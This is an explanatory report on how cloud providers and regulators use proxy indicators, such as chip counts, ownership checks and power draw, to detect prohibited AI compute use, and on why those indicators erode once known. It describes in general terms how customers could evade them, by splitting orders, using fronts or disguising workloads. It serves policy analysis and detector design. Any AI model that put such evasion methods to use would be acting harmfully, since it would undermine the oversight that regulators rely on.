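# Proxy indicators for detecting misuse of AI compute, and how they erode once known

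## What a proxy indicator is and who watches AI compute

Cloud companies rent out computing power over the internet and mostly do not see what their customers do with it. Suppose a customer rents 6,000 AI chips for ninety days. The cloud company has the customer's name and billing address, knows which chips the customer uses and for how many hours, and can measure the electricity they draw. It does not see whether the customer is training a new AI model, running a finished one for paying users, or simulating the weather. Most of this work is lawful, but a government may want advance notice of some of it, and some of it is illegal if the real customer is not the one named on the bill.

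Anyone trying to catch unlawful uses of AI compute has to rely on outside signs. A proxy indicator is an observable sign, fixed in advance, that stands in for a prohibited activity nobody can observe directly. An order for more than 5,000 chips could serve as one, and so could a certain pattern of power draw. Fixing the sign in advance lets a company apply it to every account alike, but it also gives customers something they can find out about and avoid. Direct evidence consists of the customer's program, its input data, the resulting model, or the word of an employee who saw them. It can prove a violation, whereas an indicator only suggests that one is more or less likely.

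Export law and banking have long used indicators about customers and transactions, called red flags. A red flag obliges someone to look closer but does not prove that anything is wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, applies the term to abnormal circumstances suggesting that goods may be going to an improper use, user or destination. One of its examples is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. An exporter who notices a red flag must ask about it, and may go ahead with the sale if the customer can explain the order. If the customer cannot and the exporter sells anyway, the exporter risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation, which makes the sale itself an offence.

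Under the same BIS guidance, an exporter who sees no red flag generally has no duty to check the customer's story. A customer who knows the flags and shows none of them is therefore less likely to raise suspicion, and the seller may lawfully take the customer's word. BIS narrows this gap by calling its list of flags illustrative and by forbidding firms from deliberately avoiding unfavorable information.

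Banking standards are similarly cautious about a single sign. *Virtual Assets Red Flag Indicators of Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* (2020) is a guide from FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. It says that one indicator is not necessarily proof of crime, but that several together, with little or no business reason behind them, warrant further monitoring and examination and, where appropriate, a report to the authorities.

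### Chips, training and FLOP

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once. Operators put several chips in each server and link the servers into a cluster with a fast network, so that thousands of chips can work on a single job. A data centre is the building that houses, powers and cools the clusters.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer feeds in large amounts of data while an algorithm scores the model's outputs and changes the parameters to improve them. Developers also refine trained models on smaller datasets, which takes far less computing than the original training. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

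The usual measure of the size of a job is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as a multiplication. An estimate of the total needs four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of that peak in actual use × seconds of use

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies can observe, estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips ninety days, if the chips achieve 34% of their peak performance. On the same assumptions, the customer with 6,000 chips could perform about 10^25 operations in that time.

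That figure is an upper limit, so the cloud company knows that the customer cannot have completed a run of 10^26 operations on these machines in that time. The company cannot tell from the figure whether the 10^25 operations went into one model, ten small ones or none, or whether the customer is also using chips in someone else's data centre.

### Four kinds of misuse

A developer may carry out a large training run without a report or permission that the law requires. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and directed the government to make US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained models on that scale. Heim and colleagues explain that such rules are based on size because new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, are likely to appear first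 in models that took a great deal of computing to train. Any such rule depends on somebody being able to tell when training is under way. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that many proposals for regulation implicitly rely on this ability.

Another kind of misuse depends on who the customer is. A training run that is lawful for one company may be forbidden to another, even though the chips do the same work. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned suppliers that they might need a licence to provide chips to a cloud company if they knew that it would train models for parties headquartered in China or Macau and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary rental remained legal. In August 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc,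 2026) still described Chinese firms as legally renting abroad the chips that they could not buy. In November, BIS released an interim rule restricting remote access for companies headquartered in countries such as China, Russia and Iran, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. The rules thus changed within a few months, and measurements of activity in a data centre would not have shown the difference. To police this kind of misuse, a cloud company has to know who owns and controls its customer.

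Stolen and fraudulent accounts undermine that knowledge. An intruder may use a legitimate customer's account, or somebody may open a new one with forged papers or another person's bank card. Heim and colleagues note that customers can falsify much of the information that cloud companies collect about them, and that in 2024 websites already claimed to sell convincing images of identity documents made with neural networks. Such accounts may use only a modest amount of computing, which a threshold meant for giant training runs will miss. A similar misuse is covert cryptocurrency mining, in which somebody secretly uses hardware to generate digital money. Researchers were looking for it in the activity counters built into processors as early as 2019, well before the present interest in hidden AI training.

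Lastly, people can use a finished model to cause harm, for example by committing fraud or breaking into computer systems. Heim and colleagues also consider a model that does damage by spreading between machines like a computer worm. Outside signs are weakest for this group. The amount of computing used for inference indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast, but not what they produce, since a harmful answer takes about as much calculation as a harmless one of the same length. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a cloud company could not cut off one particular model without looking directly at the customer's code or data.

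### Who can watch, and what they cannot read

Compute providers, the companies that rent out the hardware, are closest to the activity. They need billing records to charge their customers, and they monitor power and network traffic to keep the machines working properly. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that they often already collected detailed technical measurements to improve their service. But providers design their systems so that staff ordinarily cannot inspect customers' code or data, and they commit not to look at customer data without permission unless they must do so to keep the cluster running or to comply with the law.

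There are good commercial reasons for this restraint. A large training run can cost tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who copies the resulting parameters has the model. The data may include medical files or other personal records that privacy law protects. Some providers, such as Google, also build AI models, so a customer who gave the provider access to its code might be giving it to a competitor.

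A chip maker has less contact with the users but can attach conditions to its sales. Nvidia has begun requiring data-centre partners to give 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients, and to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system if they want to keep their official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. The 51% condition is a crude proxy indicator because it concerns who a data centre's clients are and doesn't directly measure what any one of them does.

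Regulators can demand records and punish those who withhold them, but they usually learn about a data centre from someone else's reports. Stanciuc reported that BIS had to map how Chinese firms were renting chips overseas before it wrote its new rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a method that needs no one's cooperation, infrared imaging that can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. Such an image shows that a large facility exists but very little about the work inside.

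Outside inspection is meant for cases where nobody can trust the operator. An AI developer that owns its data centres has no independent provider to check on it, so Heim and colleagues suggest that it may need to be inspected directly. The same problem is more serious in a treaty between states. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed the method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* for this situation. The inspector meters the whole facility's electricity and does not have to rely on anything the operator declares. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) goes further and assumes that a cloud company's many apparent customers may all be acting for one party.

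Operators may be least willing to admit the inspectors who most need access, particularly those sent by a rival government. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists developers' usual reasons for keeping outsiders away from their systems: intellectual property, the privacy of the people in the data, legal uncertainty and the safety of the system itself. Many recent chips contain a protected area that may offer a way around this problem. A customer could use it to prove one fact about a job, such as which data it used, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated these techniques in commercial operation. Until somebody does, anyone monitoring AI compute depends largely on proxies.

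### Error rates, adaptation and drift

Two numbers describe how well an indicator works. The detection rate is the share of prohibited cases that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of permitted cases that it flags. Neither means much alone, since an indicator that flagged every customer would have a perfect detection rate. Kimpson and colleagues tested a detector on simulated power readings, with an operator who made no attempt to hide. It caught at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The permitted activity in that test was inference, so the false-alarm rate might be different at a data centre that runs weather simulations.

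The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as a case. A rate of 1% per customer per year is very low, but 1% per five-minute reading would give about three false alarms a day on a single cluster that is not being misused.

The base rate is the share of prohibited cases among all the cases being monitored. If violations are very rare, even a detector with very low error rates can raise more false alarms than true ones, because there are so many innocent customers. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

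Erosion is a decline in how well an indicator separates prohibited from permitted activity. The detection rate may fall, the false-alarm rate may rise, or both. Adaptation is erosion caused by people changing their behaviour because they know about the indicator. For example, a customer who has heard that providers report large orders might split one order among several providers. Drift is erosion caused by changes in technology or ordinary practice, without anyone trying to evade detection. For example, some people treated high numerical precision as a sign of training, but developers have since trained large models at low precision, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates precision as an unreliable way to tell training from inference.

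A provider can correct for drift by measuring current workloads again and updating its indicators as chips and algorithms change. Heim and colleagues expect deliberate disguise to be harder to track, because the alterations may be smaller and less predictable than natural variation, and they advise providers to test their methods against mock evaders before using them. Disguise is also harder to notice. A provider can count the flags it raises but not the violations it misses, so a drop in flags could mean that customers have stopped breaking the rule or that they have learned to avoid detection.

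## How indicators of prohibited use are chosen

Somebody has to choose an indicator before the misuse happens, often without having seen a single confirmed case. The choice comes down to six steps:

1. State the prohibited act exactly.
2. Ask what nobody could do it without.
3. Find out which traces of those things somebody already records.
4. Check how often lawful customers leave the same traces.
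5. Set a cut-off, if the trace comes in degrees.
6. Fix what happens after a flag.

Proposals for monitoring cloud customers deal with most of these questions, though rarely in this order.

### A barred company rents chips

The customer in the earlier example, who rents 6,000 chips for ninety days, might be a company registered in Singapore, with a parent headquartered in Beijing, that wants to train a large model on Nvidia H100s in a Malaysian data centre.

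Until recently it was unclear whether US law prohibited Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. BIS had advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. But it did not specify whether this applied when a Chinese company rented chips that stayed in the third country, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

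BIS defined the act in November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives a barred company more than a threshold amount of computing power. A company is barred if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", BIS's measure of chips' peak speed adjusted for the precision of their arithmetic, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and the Singapore company wants eight times that number.

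A company training a large AI model cannot do without thousands of chips running for weeks, a fast network between them, an account in some name, someone to pay, training data going in and a finished model coming out. If the company has a parent in Beijing, that need not leave any trace in the data centre, because its staff can log in from outside China and pay from a non-Chinese bank. Signs of identity are therefore easier to change than signs of scale, since most of them depend on habits rather than on what the job needs.

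The data centre already records much of this, including how many chips the company uses and for how long, how the company pays, which network addresses its staff log in from, and how much data enters and leaves. The data centre's operator may not know who owns the company's parent, so it has to ask.

How useful an indicator is depends partly on how lawful customers behave. In an invented example, a provider has 10,000 customers. Forty of them rent more than 750 chips, and two of those forty are fronts for barred companies. A flag on chip count catches both fronts and thirty-eight lawful customers. A flag on logins from China might catch 300 customers, only one of them a front, since plenty of lawful businesses have staff or users there. If the provider requires both signs, it might flag only four customers, including one front, and miss the other front. A provider with time to question forty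 customers would do better to start from the chip count and ask each large customer who owns it.

The cut-off depends on what the rule is for. On Heim and colleagues' assumptions about H100s, 750 chips would take almost twenty years to perform 10^26 operations, the size of training run that the revoked Executive Order 14110 addressed. BIS's figure is therefore far too low to single out the largest training runs, but it was meant to limit what barred companies can rent, and 750 chips can do a lot of useful work. Because the figure measures capacity, a data centre can also apply it when the customer signs the contract, without waiting for a total number of operations to accumulate.

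For red flags, the November rule mostly requires a supplier to ask whether the data centre's customers include barred companies. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, the supplier has a red flag to resolve before it ships. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts it more starkly, saying the law presumes that a supplier who gets no answer knows of a prohibited use. A data centre's silence therefore counts as an indicator of prohibited use, and the data centre does not get its chips.

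### Who the customer is

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out what such questions might cover three years before BIS asked them. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify who a customer was before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed that the government require such checks, modelled on banks' know-your-customer (KYC) duty to verify who their clients are and who ultimately owns or controls them.

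The checks would start only at roughly the amount of computing developers had used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the day. Egan and Heim expected this to affect a handful of models. They had the cost of similar checks in banking in mind, and cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Providers would monitor usage as it grew and check customers approaching the threshold before they crossed it. The government would revise the threshold regularly.

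A customer above the threshold would provide proof of incorporation, lists of directors and board members, and the names of its beneficial owners. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner: anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. The customer would also describe in general terms how it planned to use the compute. The provider would check the company's details against government registers and, where relevant, look into anyone subletting chips from the customer.

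The government would then define a "high-risk" profile and require providers to report customers who matched it. Some of the suggested factors can be checked by looking up a name, for instance on the US sanctions list or on the Entity List of firms that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Others require judgement, such as the "strong links to a country of concern" that Egan and Heim suggest looking for. These links could include an owner based there, board members with significant ties, senior managers currently affiliated with its research institutions, network addresses that originate there, or large flows of data in either direction. An unclear source of funding would also count, as would a request for much more computing than developers typically need for the most advanced models.

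These signs vary widely in quality. Ownership is closest to the prohibited act, because export law defines a barred company largely by its parent. A manager's post at a Chinese university is a much weaker sign, since many scientists with such posts have nothing to do with any violation. Network addresses are weaker still, because lawful customers' staff travel and a determined customer can disguise its address. Egan and Heim list all of these without weights, which is reasonable in a first proposal but leaves a provider to guess how many weak signs justify a report.

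Funding deserves more attention than its one line in the list. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, 6,000 chips for ninety days cost about $26 million, and a young company with no visible revenue ought to be able to explain who supplied that money. Egan and Heim would let a provider withdraw access if the customer could not. Many honest start-ups live on private investment, so a lack of visible revenue is useful mainly because it prompts the provider to ask a question whose answer can be checked.

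Egan and Heim treat mismatches between stated and actual use separately, as part of monitoring customers who have passed the first checks. A customer might say that it runs a finished model for paying users while its usage looks like training, or it might order far more chips than its stated project needs. An advantage of this indicator is that the provider can judge customers against their own stated purpose. But Egan and Heim admit that providers would find it hard to verify that purpose, because they cannot look inside the job and both training and inference can use enormous amounts of computing. They suggest starting with the type of cluster, the way its chips are networked and the hours of use, all of which the provider knows from the order.

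### What providers record and what customers can falsify

In 2024, Heim, Egan and their co-authors described four roles for compute providers. As securer, a provider protects buildings, machines and networks to prevent model theft. As record keeper, it stores customers' identities and usage for possible later use. As verifier, it compares those records with what customers have claimed. As enforcer, it reduces or cuts off a customer's access.

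Indicators depend on all four roles. The record keeper holds the traces, the verifier applies the test, and the enforcer acts if the explanation isn't good enough. The securer keeps intruders from taking over accounts, which would put the wrong name on the provider's records. Heim and colleagues rated record keeping and account suspension highly feasible with the tools of 2024. They were more cautious about verification, and thought that ordinary security measures would stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers.

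They also went through the data that providers hold and judged how far a customer could falsify or disguise each kind:

| Kind of data | Examples | Did providers already collect it in 2024? | Could a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, network addresses, device language | Yes | Potentially much of it |
| Billing-related technical data | Hardware ordered, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
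| Cluster measurements | Power consumption, traffic between servers | Yes | To some extent, by changing the job, probably with a loss of performance |
| Server measurements | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some did | To some extent, by changing the job, probably with a loss of performance |
| Contents of the job | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

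These ratings are judgements, because Heim and colleagues did not try to evade detection in a working data centre. They based their survey of the data on conversations with providers, privacy policies and other public information.

The first two rows differ because of who produces each record. A provider assigns the chips and counts the hours on its own machines. If the Singapore company wants 6,000 chips for ninety days, the provider must switch on that many for that long, so the company cannot lower the count without getting less computing. Both sides also have a reason to check the bill, since an error would cost one of them money.

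Most identity data comes from the customer, who types in the name, uploads the documents and chooses the device and connection from which its staff log in. A provider can compare a company's papers with a public register, but that only helps if the register is accurate and identifies the real owner. For large customers, Heim and colleagues recommend borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer or its owners. This would be too expensive to do for every cloud account but affordable for a few dozen.

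Billing records track computing by account, so if one company rents through several accounts, each may have an accurate record of modest use. The provider can add up the company's use only if it knows the accounts belong together, so the most reliable data in the table depends on the least reliable. Banks have the same problem with structuring, in which a customer divides a transaction into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold.

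Power and network measurements fall between these extremes, because the provider owns the meter but the customer's program determines the reading. Heim and colleagues thought that a customer could disguise its power draw only with a substantial loss of efficiency, and that disguising network traffic might cause a similar loss. They suggested that for a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, the losses might be large enough to rule out many forms of disguise. They did not measure these losses.

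A provider can estimate how much computing a customer has used in two ways, and would probably begin with the cruder one, which calculates total FLOP from billing data and an assumed rate of use. This estimate is good enough to pick out the few customers who could have carried out a very large run. The other method uses measurements such as the counters inside each chip, the flow of data through its memory or its power consumption. These measurements can give a more accurate figure, but the provider would need terms of service that cover them, and the customer can influence them to some extent.

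### What the job looks like

A provider that applies the November 2026 rule may also need to know what kind of job its customer is running. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the models that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, but not those that incorporate generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Two barred companies could therefore rent the same number of chips in the same building, and the exemption would cover only one of them.

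Workload classification means inferring the kind of job from outside signs. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of chips, keep them busy at a fairly constant rate, and exchange little data with the internet while they ran. The chips would also communicate with each other in particular patterns, because developers divide a large model among many chips, which must then share partial results. A service that answers users' questions, by contrast, receives requests and sends answers all day.

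To turn such features into an indicator, Heim and colleagues recommend that a provider first list the hardware configurations that could efficiently train a leading model, which may be few. The provider then runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration, records the measurements, and uses them to set thresholds by hand or to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort jobs into categories. Once the system is in use, the provider identifies each customer who wants a listed configuration, asks what they intend to run, compares the answer with the automated classification, and follows up the doubtful cases.

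Asking customers to describe their jobs first makes the technical problem easier, because the provider only has to check whether a job matches its description rather than identify it from scratch. A false declaration may also be easier to punish than an ambiguous power curve. It is less clear how well classifiers can do this check. Heim and colleagues cite one that reached 95% accuracy across ten types of AI model, but on data from a research cluster where nobody was trying to disguise their work.

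Applying the exemption for recommender systems requires information that this method was not designed to provide. Heim and colleagues list a model's design among the properties that a provider cannot verify without seeing code or data, and whether a recommender contains a generative component is part of its design. BIS has attached reporting requirements to the exemption, so in practice its application will probably depend heavily on what customers report.

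### Signs fixed in advance and patterns found by comparison

All the signs described so far start from a known concern. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes such signs from patterns that a provider discovers by comparing customers. The paper covers companies that run trained models on material that customers send in, such as photographs in which the model finds faces. Such a company handles both the customer's input and the model's output, so it has many more possible signs to choose from than a company that only rents out chips.

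Their main example of misuse is surveillance by face recognition, for which they suggest several indicators that a provider could specify in advance. A high rate of requests, many faces in a single image, or a large number of different faces over time might each point to surveillance of a population. Repeated attempts to find the same person in pictures from different settings might mean that somebody is tracking that person. A customer whose pictures repeatedly contain both faces and placards may be screening protests.

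Lawful customers can produce the same signs. A service that sorts holiday photographs would also send many images of faces, and a newspaper archive contains many photographs of placards. Javadi and colleagues therefore describe the signs as reasons for review. They note that Microsoft already limited the rate of requests to its face service and that Amazon would not detect more than 100 faces in one image, though they could not tell whether Amazon's limit was related to surveillance.

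The other approach is to profile how each customer normally behaves and look for departures from that profile, much as network security systems look for unusual traffic. The provider does not need to know in advance what form the misuse will take. A customer might suddenly use face recognition far more than before, or combine it with a service the customer had never used. The provider can also compare customers with one another, on the assumption that most of them behave properly and that any who differ from the rest are worth checking.

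Comparing customers' usage can reveal misuse that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't specify a prohibited act. The provider learns only that something is unusual, which is also true of a successful product launch. The method also requires many customers to compare. A face-recognition service may have thousands, but a company that rents clusters of several thousand chips may have only a dozen, each with its own way of working. For large training runs, indicators specified in advance therefore seem more practical, supplemented by comparing each customer's usage with its own history. If a customer has run the same service for a year and its usage pattern changes overnight, the provider can reasonably call to ask why.

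More detailed traces also create legal problems. Some of the data in these examples is personal, and European data-protection law sets especially strict conditions for sensitive kinds. Javadi and colleagues thought a provider would probably need explicit consent from the people concerned, but it could not identify them without first processing their data. Under the EU liability rules then in force, a provider that discovered illegal activity also had to act on it quickly, which gave it a reason not to look. Request counts and other aggregate figures reveal less and mostly avoid the privacy problem. Javadi and colleagues did not test any of their indicators and left their accuracy to later research.

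### What the United States proposed in 2024 and adopted in 2026

The first official attempt to make American cloud companies identify their customers was much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme. In January 2024 the Commerce Department published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed under Executive Order 14110 and a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity. It covered practically every company that rents out processing, storage or networks, and its identity checks applied to all foreign customers, whether they wanted one small server or 10,000 AI chips.

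Each provider would have had to run a Customer Identification Program. Mondaq's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) lists the minimum information on a potential foreign customer: account number, physical and email addresses, telephone numbers, means of payment and network addresses. The provider would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, and make sure its foreign resellers did the same. It would also have had to report any transaction it knew, or had reason to believe, could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity.

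Heim and colleagues rate most of the data on the list as easy to falsify. They also note that a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security had criticised universal checks on foreign customers as ineffective against cyber threats, bad for privacy and harmful to American providers' competitiveness. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal had no coherent scope and gave providers too little guidance on what a "risk-based" identification programme would require. It also argued that the definition of a US provider did not account for which companies have access to customer information, and that the department should first promote industry-vetted programmes against abuse.

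The Commerce Department appears never to have finalized the rule. Executive Order 14110, one of the rule's two bases, is no longer in force. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a March 2025 copy of the document.

Know-your-customer (KYC) duties came instead through chip export rules. In January 2026 BIS published a rule allowing certain chip exports to China on several conditions, including that the recipient use rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule, which took effect on the 19th, extended KYC checks to data centres worldwide. Suppliers are expected to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including whether barred parties directly or indirectly own or control them. The rule also covers intermediaries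 that train models on a barred company's behalf, and it counts linked data centres together. Operators already serving barred companies above the cut-off had ninety days to obtain a licence to continue.

The rule's legal basis is not entirely secure. WilmerHale notes that BIS earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to regulate remote access. The National Law Review reports, with open amusement, that BIS now maintains its 2023 wording had always prohibited renting chips to Chinese companies. The November rule is also interim, and BIS invited comments on it until January 2027.

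BIS has thus adopted the ownership part of Egan and Heim's scheme and combined it with a quantity threshold. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to learn early about any developer, American or foreign, working at the largest scale. A rule about barred companies does not achieve that.

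## The theory of why a known indicator loses value

Barred companies can read the November 2026 rule as easily as suppliers can, including its chip threshold and the questions suppliers must ask. Economists and social scientists noticed long ago that an indicator often becomes less informative once officials start to act on it.

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that appears to be by the British economist Charles Goodhart, reports that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called Britain's experience with the system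 it adopted in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy".

Goodhart stated the observation as a law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the papers the next year. He said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

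The evidence behind the law was thin. *Goodhart's law* describes the law as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. An oil shock and a property boom and bust disrupted the economy in 1973 and 1974, so some of the decline would probably have happened without targeting. The contrast between targeted and untargeted measures suggested that targeting also had an effect, but that contrast may have another explanation. A bank that picks the steadiest of several measures is partly picking one that was steady by chance, and such a measure tends to become less steady whether or not it is targeted.

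According to the same account, regulators can also contribute to an indicator's loss of value. Officials who have set a target want to show that they are meeting it, so they may hold back when they notice manipulation. A compute provider that earns millions from a large customer has a similar reason not to closely examine a reading just under the cut-off.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell formulated a related law, arguably before Goodhart did. It says that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). In a school experiment in Texarkana, for example, contractors whose pay depended on gains in pupils' test scores taught the answers to questions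 on the final test. The scores no longer measured what the pupils knew, and the pupils presumably missed some real teaching. Similarly, if customers ran their AI jobs less efficiently to look harmless, the indicators would become less reliable and the jobs would waste compute.

### Four mechanisms, only one of them evasion

Neither law explains how the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. To see how they differ, suppose that a provider gives each customer a suspicion score:

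M = G + X

Here M is the score, G is the customer's actual involvement in the prohibited activity, and X is everything else that affects the reading.

If X is random noise, the customers with the highest scores will tend to have both a high G and a high X, so they will be less guilty, on average, than their scores suggest. This is the regressional variant, and it affects every imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, compares it to choosing basketball players by height alone. The paper calls it the easiest variant to correct, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount high scores accordingly.

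The correction matters more when the noise is sometimes enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that normally distributed noise does little damage. But if extreme values are much more common in the noise than in the quantity the measure is supposed to track, the relationship can reverse among the top scores, so that a higher score goes with less of that quantity. A provider's strangest-looking account may therefore belong to a lawful customer with very unusual work, and the provider should not assume it is the most suspicious one.

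In the extremal variant, the measure moves outside the range where it was shown to work. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. A provider would have a similar problem if it calibrated a power-draw test on small clusters and then used it to identify the largest ones.

The causal variant arises when the rule-setter's own action breaks the link between measure and goal, just as building many windmills in one place can change the wind they were meant to use. If a provider smoothed the power draw of all its clusters to help its electricity supplier, power draw would no longer help it recognise training.

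The adversarial variant covers people with goals of their own who respond to the measure. An evader wants to keep G and lower M, so it changes X. This is adaptation, and Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law here. Lawful customers may respond too. A university laboratory might reshape a harmless job to lower its score and avoid a week of questions. Manheim and Garrabrant call such responses to incentives cobra effects, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred them for the reward.

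Drift does not fit neatly into any of the four variants. The extremal and causal variants come closest, but Manheim and Garrabrant define them for cases where someone uses the measure to select or intervene. Chips and algorithms change whether or not anyone is monitoring them. Regressional error is present from the start and need not grow, so it is neither drift nor adaptation.

### What a flag is worth before and after

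The damage that adaptation does to an indicator depends heavily on how rare violations are. Take a provider with 100,000 customers, of whom 1 in 1,000 is a violator. Suppose that 80% of violators show a certain sign, and so do 2% of everyone else. Of the 100 violators, 80 show it. Of the 99,900 others, 1,998 do. The provider therefore flags 2,078 customers, and the probability that any one of them is a violator is

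80 / (80 + 1,998) = 3.8%

A flagged customer is almost forty times as likely to be a violator as a customer picked at random, and the provider has to question about 26 flagged customers to find one violator.

If violators then learn about the sign and only 10% still show it, the provider flags 10 violators and the same 1,998 others. The probability that a flagged customer is a violator falls to 10 / 2,008, or 0.5%. The provider now has to question about 200 customers for each violator it finds, and it misses 90 of the 100 violators.

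The total number of flags fell by only about 3%, from 2,078 to 2,008, so a provider that watched only the total might put the drop down to chance. Drift can reduce the value of a flag just as much, but it is much easier to notice. If violators behaved as before but ordinary practice changed so that 16% of lawful customers showed the sign, again only about 0.5% of flagged customers would be violators, but the provider would see about 16,000 flags.

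### When disguise pays

Whether violators stop showing a sign depends on what it costs them. A simple calculation covers the main quantities. Let g be the gain from a successful violation, p the penalty, and c the cost of disguise. Let d0 be the probability that the provider detects an undisguised violation and d1 the probability that it detects a disguised one. If detection means losing the gain as well as paying the penalty, the expected results are:

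- violating openly: g − d0(g + p)
- violating in disguise: g − c − d1(g + p)
- complying: 0

Disguising a violation is better for a company than violating openly if c is less than (d0 − d1)(g + p). But a company that is free to comply will choose a disguised violation only if it is also worth more than zero, which requires g to exceed c + d1(g + p).

Suppose that g is 10, p is 40 and d0 is 0.9, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Violating openly has an expected result of 10 − 45, a loss of 35. The results of disguise depend on c and d1:

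| Cost of disguise (c) | Detection despite disguise (d1) | Expected result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 10 − 3 − 10 = −3 | Comply |
| 3 | 0.1 | 10 − 3 − 5 = +2 | Violate |
| 6 | 0.1 | 10 − 6 − 5 = −1 | Comply |

An indicator that misses four in five disguised violations can thus still deter if the penalty is large. With c at 3, the break-even detection rate is (10 − 3) / 50, or 14%. Raising c to 6 lowers it to 8%. If the violator is a shell company with no assets, which can lose its gain but will never pay the penalty, the break-even rate with c at 3 rises to 70%. Being able to collect penalties may therefore matter as much as the quality of the indicator.

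The calculation treats c as the known cost of a single violation, but in practice part of it may be a one-off expense. If a disguise costs 6 to develop and works for three separate training runs, it costs 2 per run, and each run has an expected gain of 3. Other costs recur, such as the slower training that Heim and colleagues expected from attempts to disguise power draw. An indicator probably lasts longer if the disguise adds a cost to every run than if it only has to be invented once. Experiments are needed to measure how large these costs are.

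The evader also has to know or estimate d1, because publishing the indicator reveals what to disguise but not necessarily how well the disguise will work. A company that wrongly believes it faces a 20% chance of detection will comply in the second row of the table, although violating would have been worthwhile. A company that overrates its disguise will violate and face a higher chance than it expected of losing its gain and paying the penalty.

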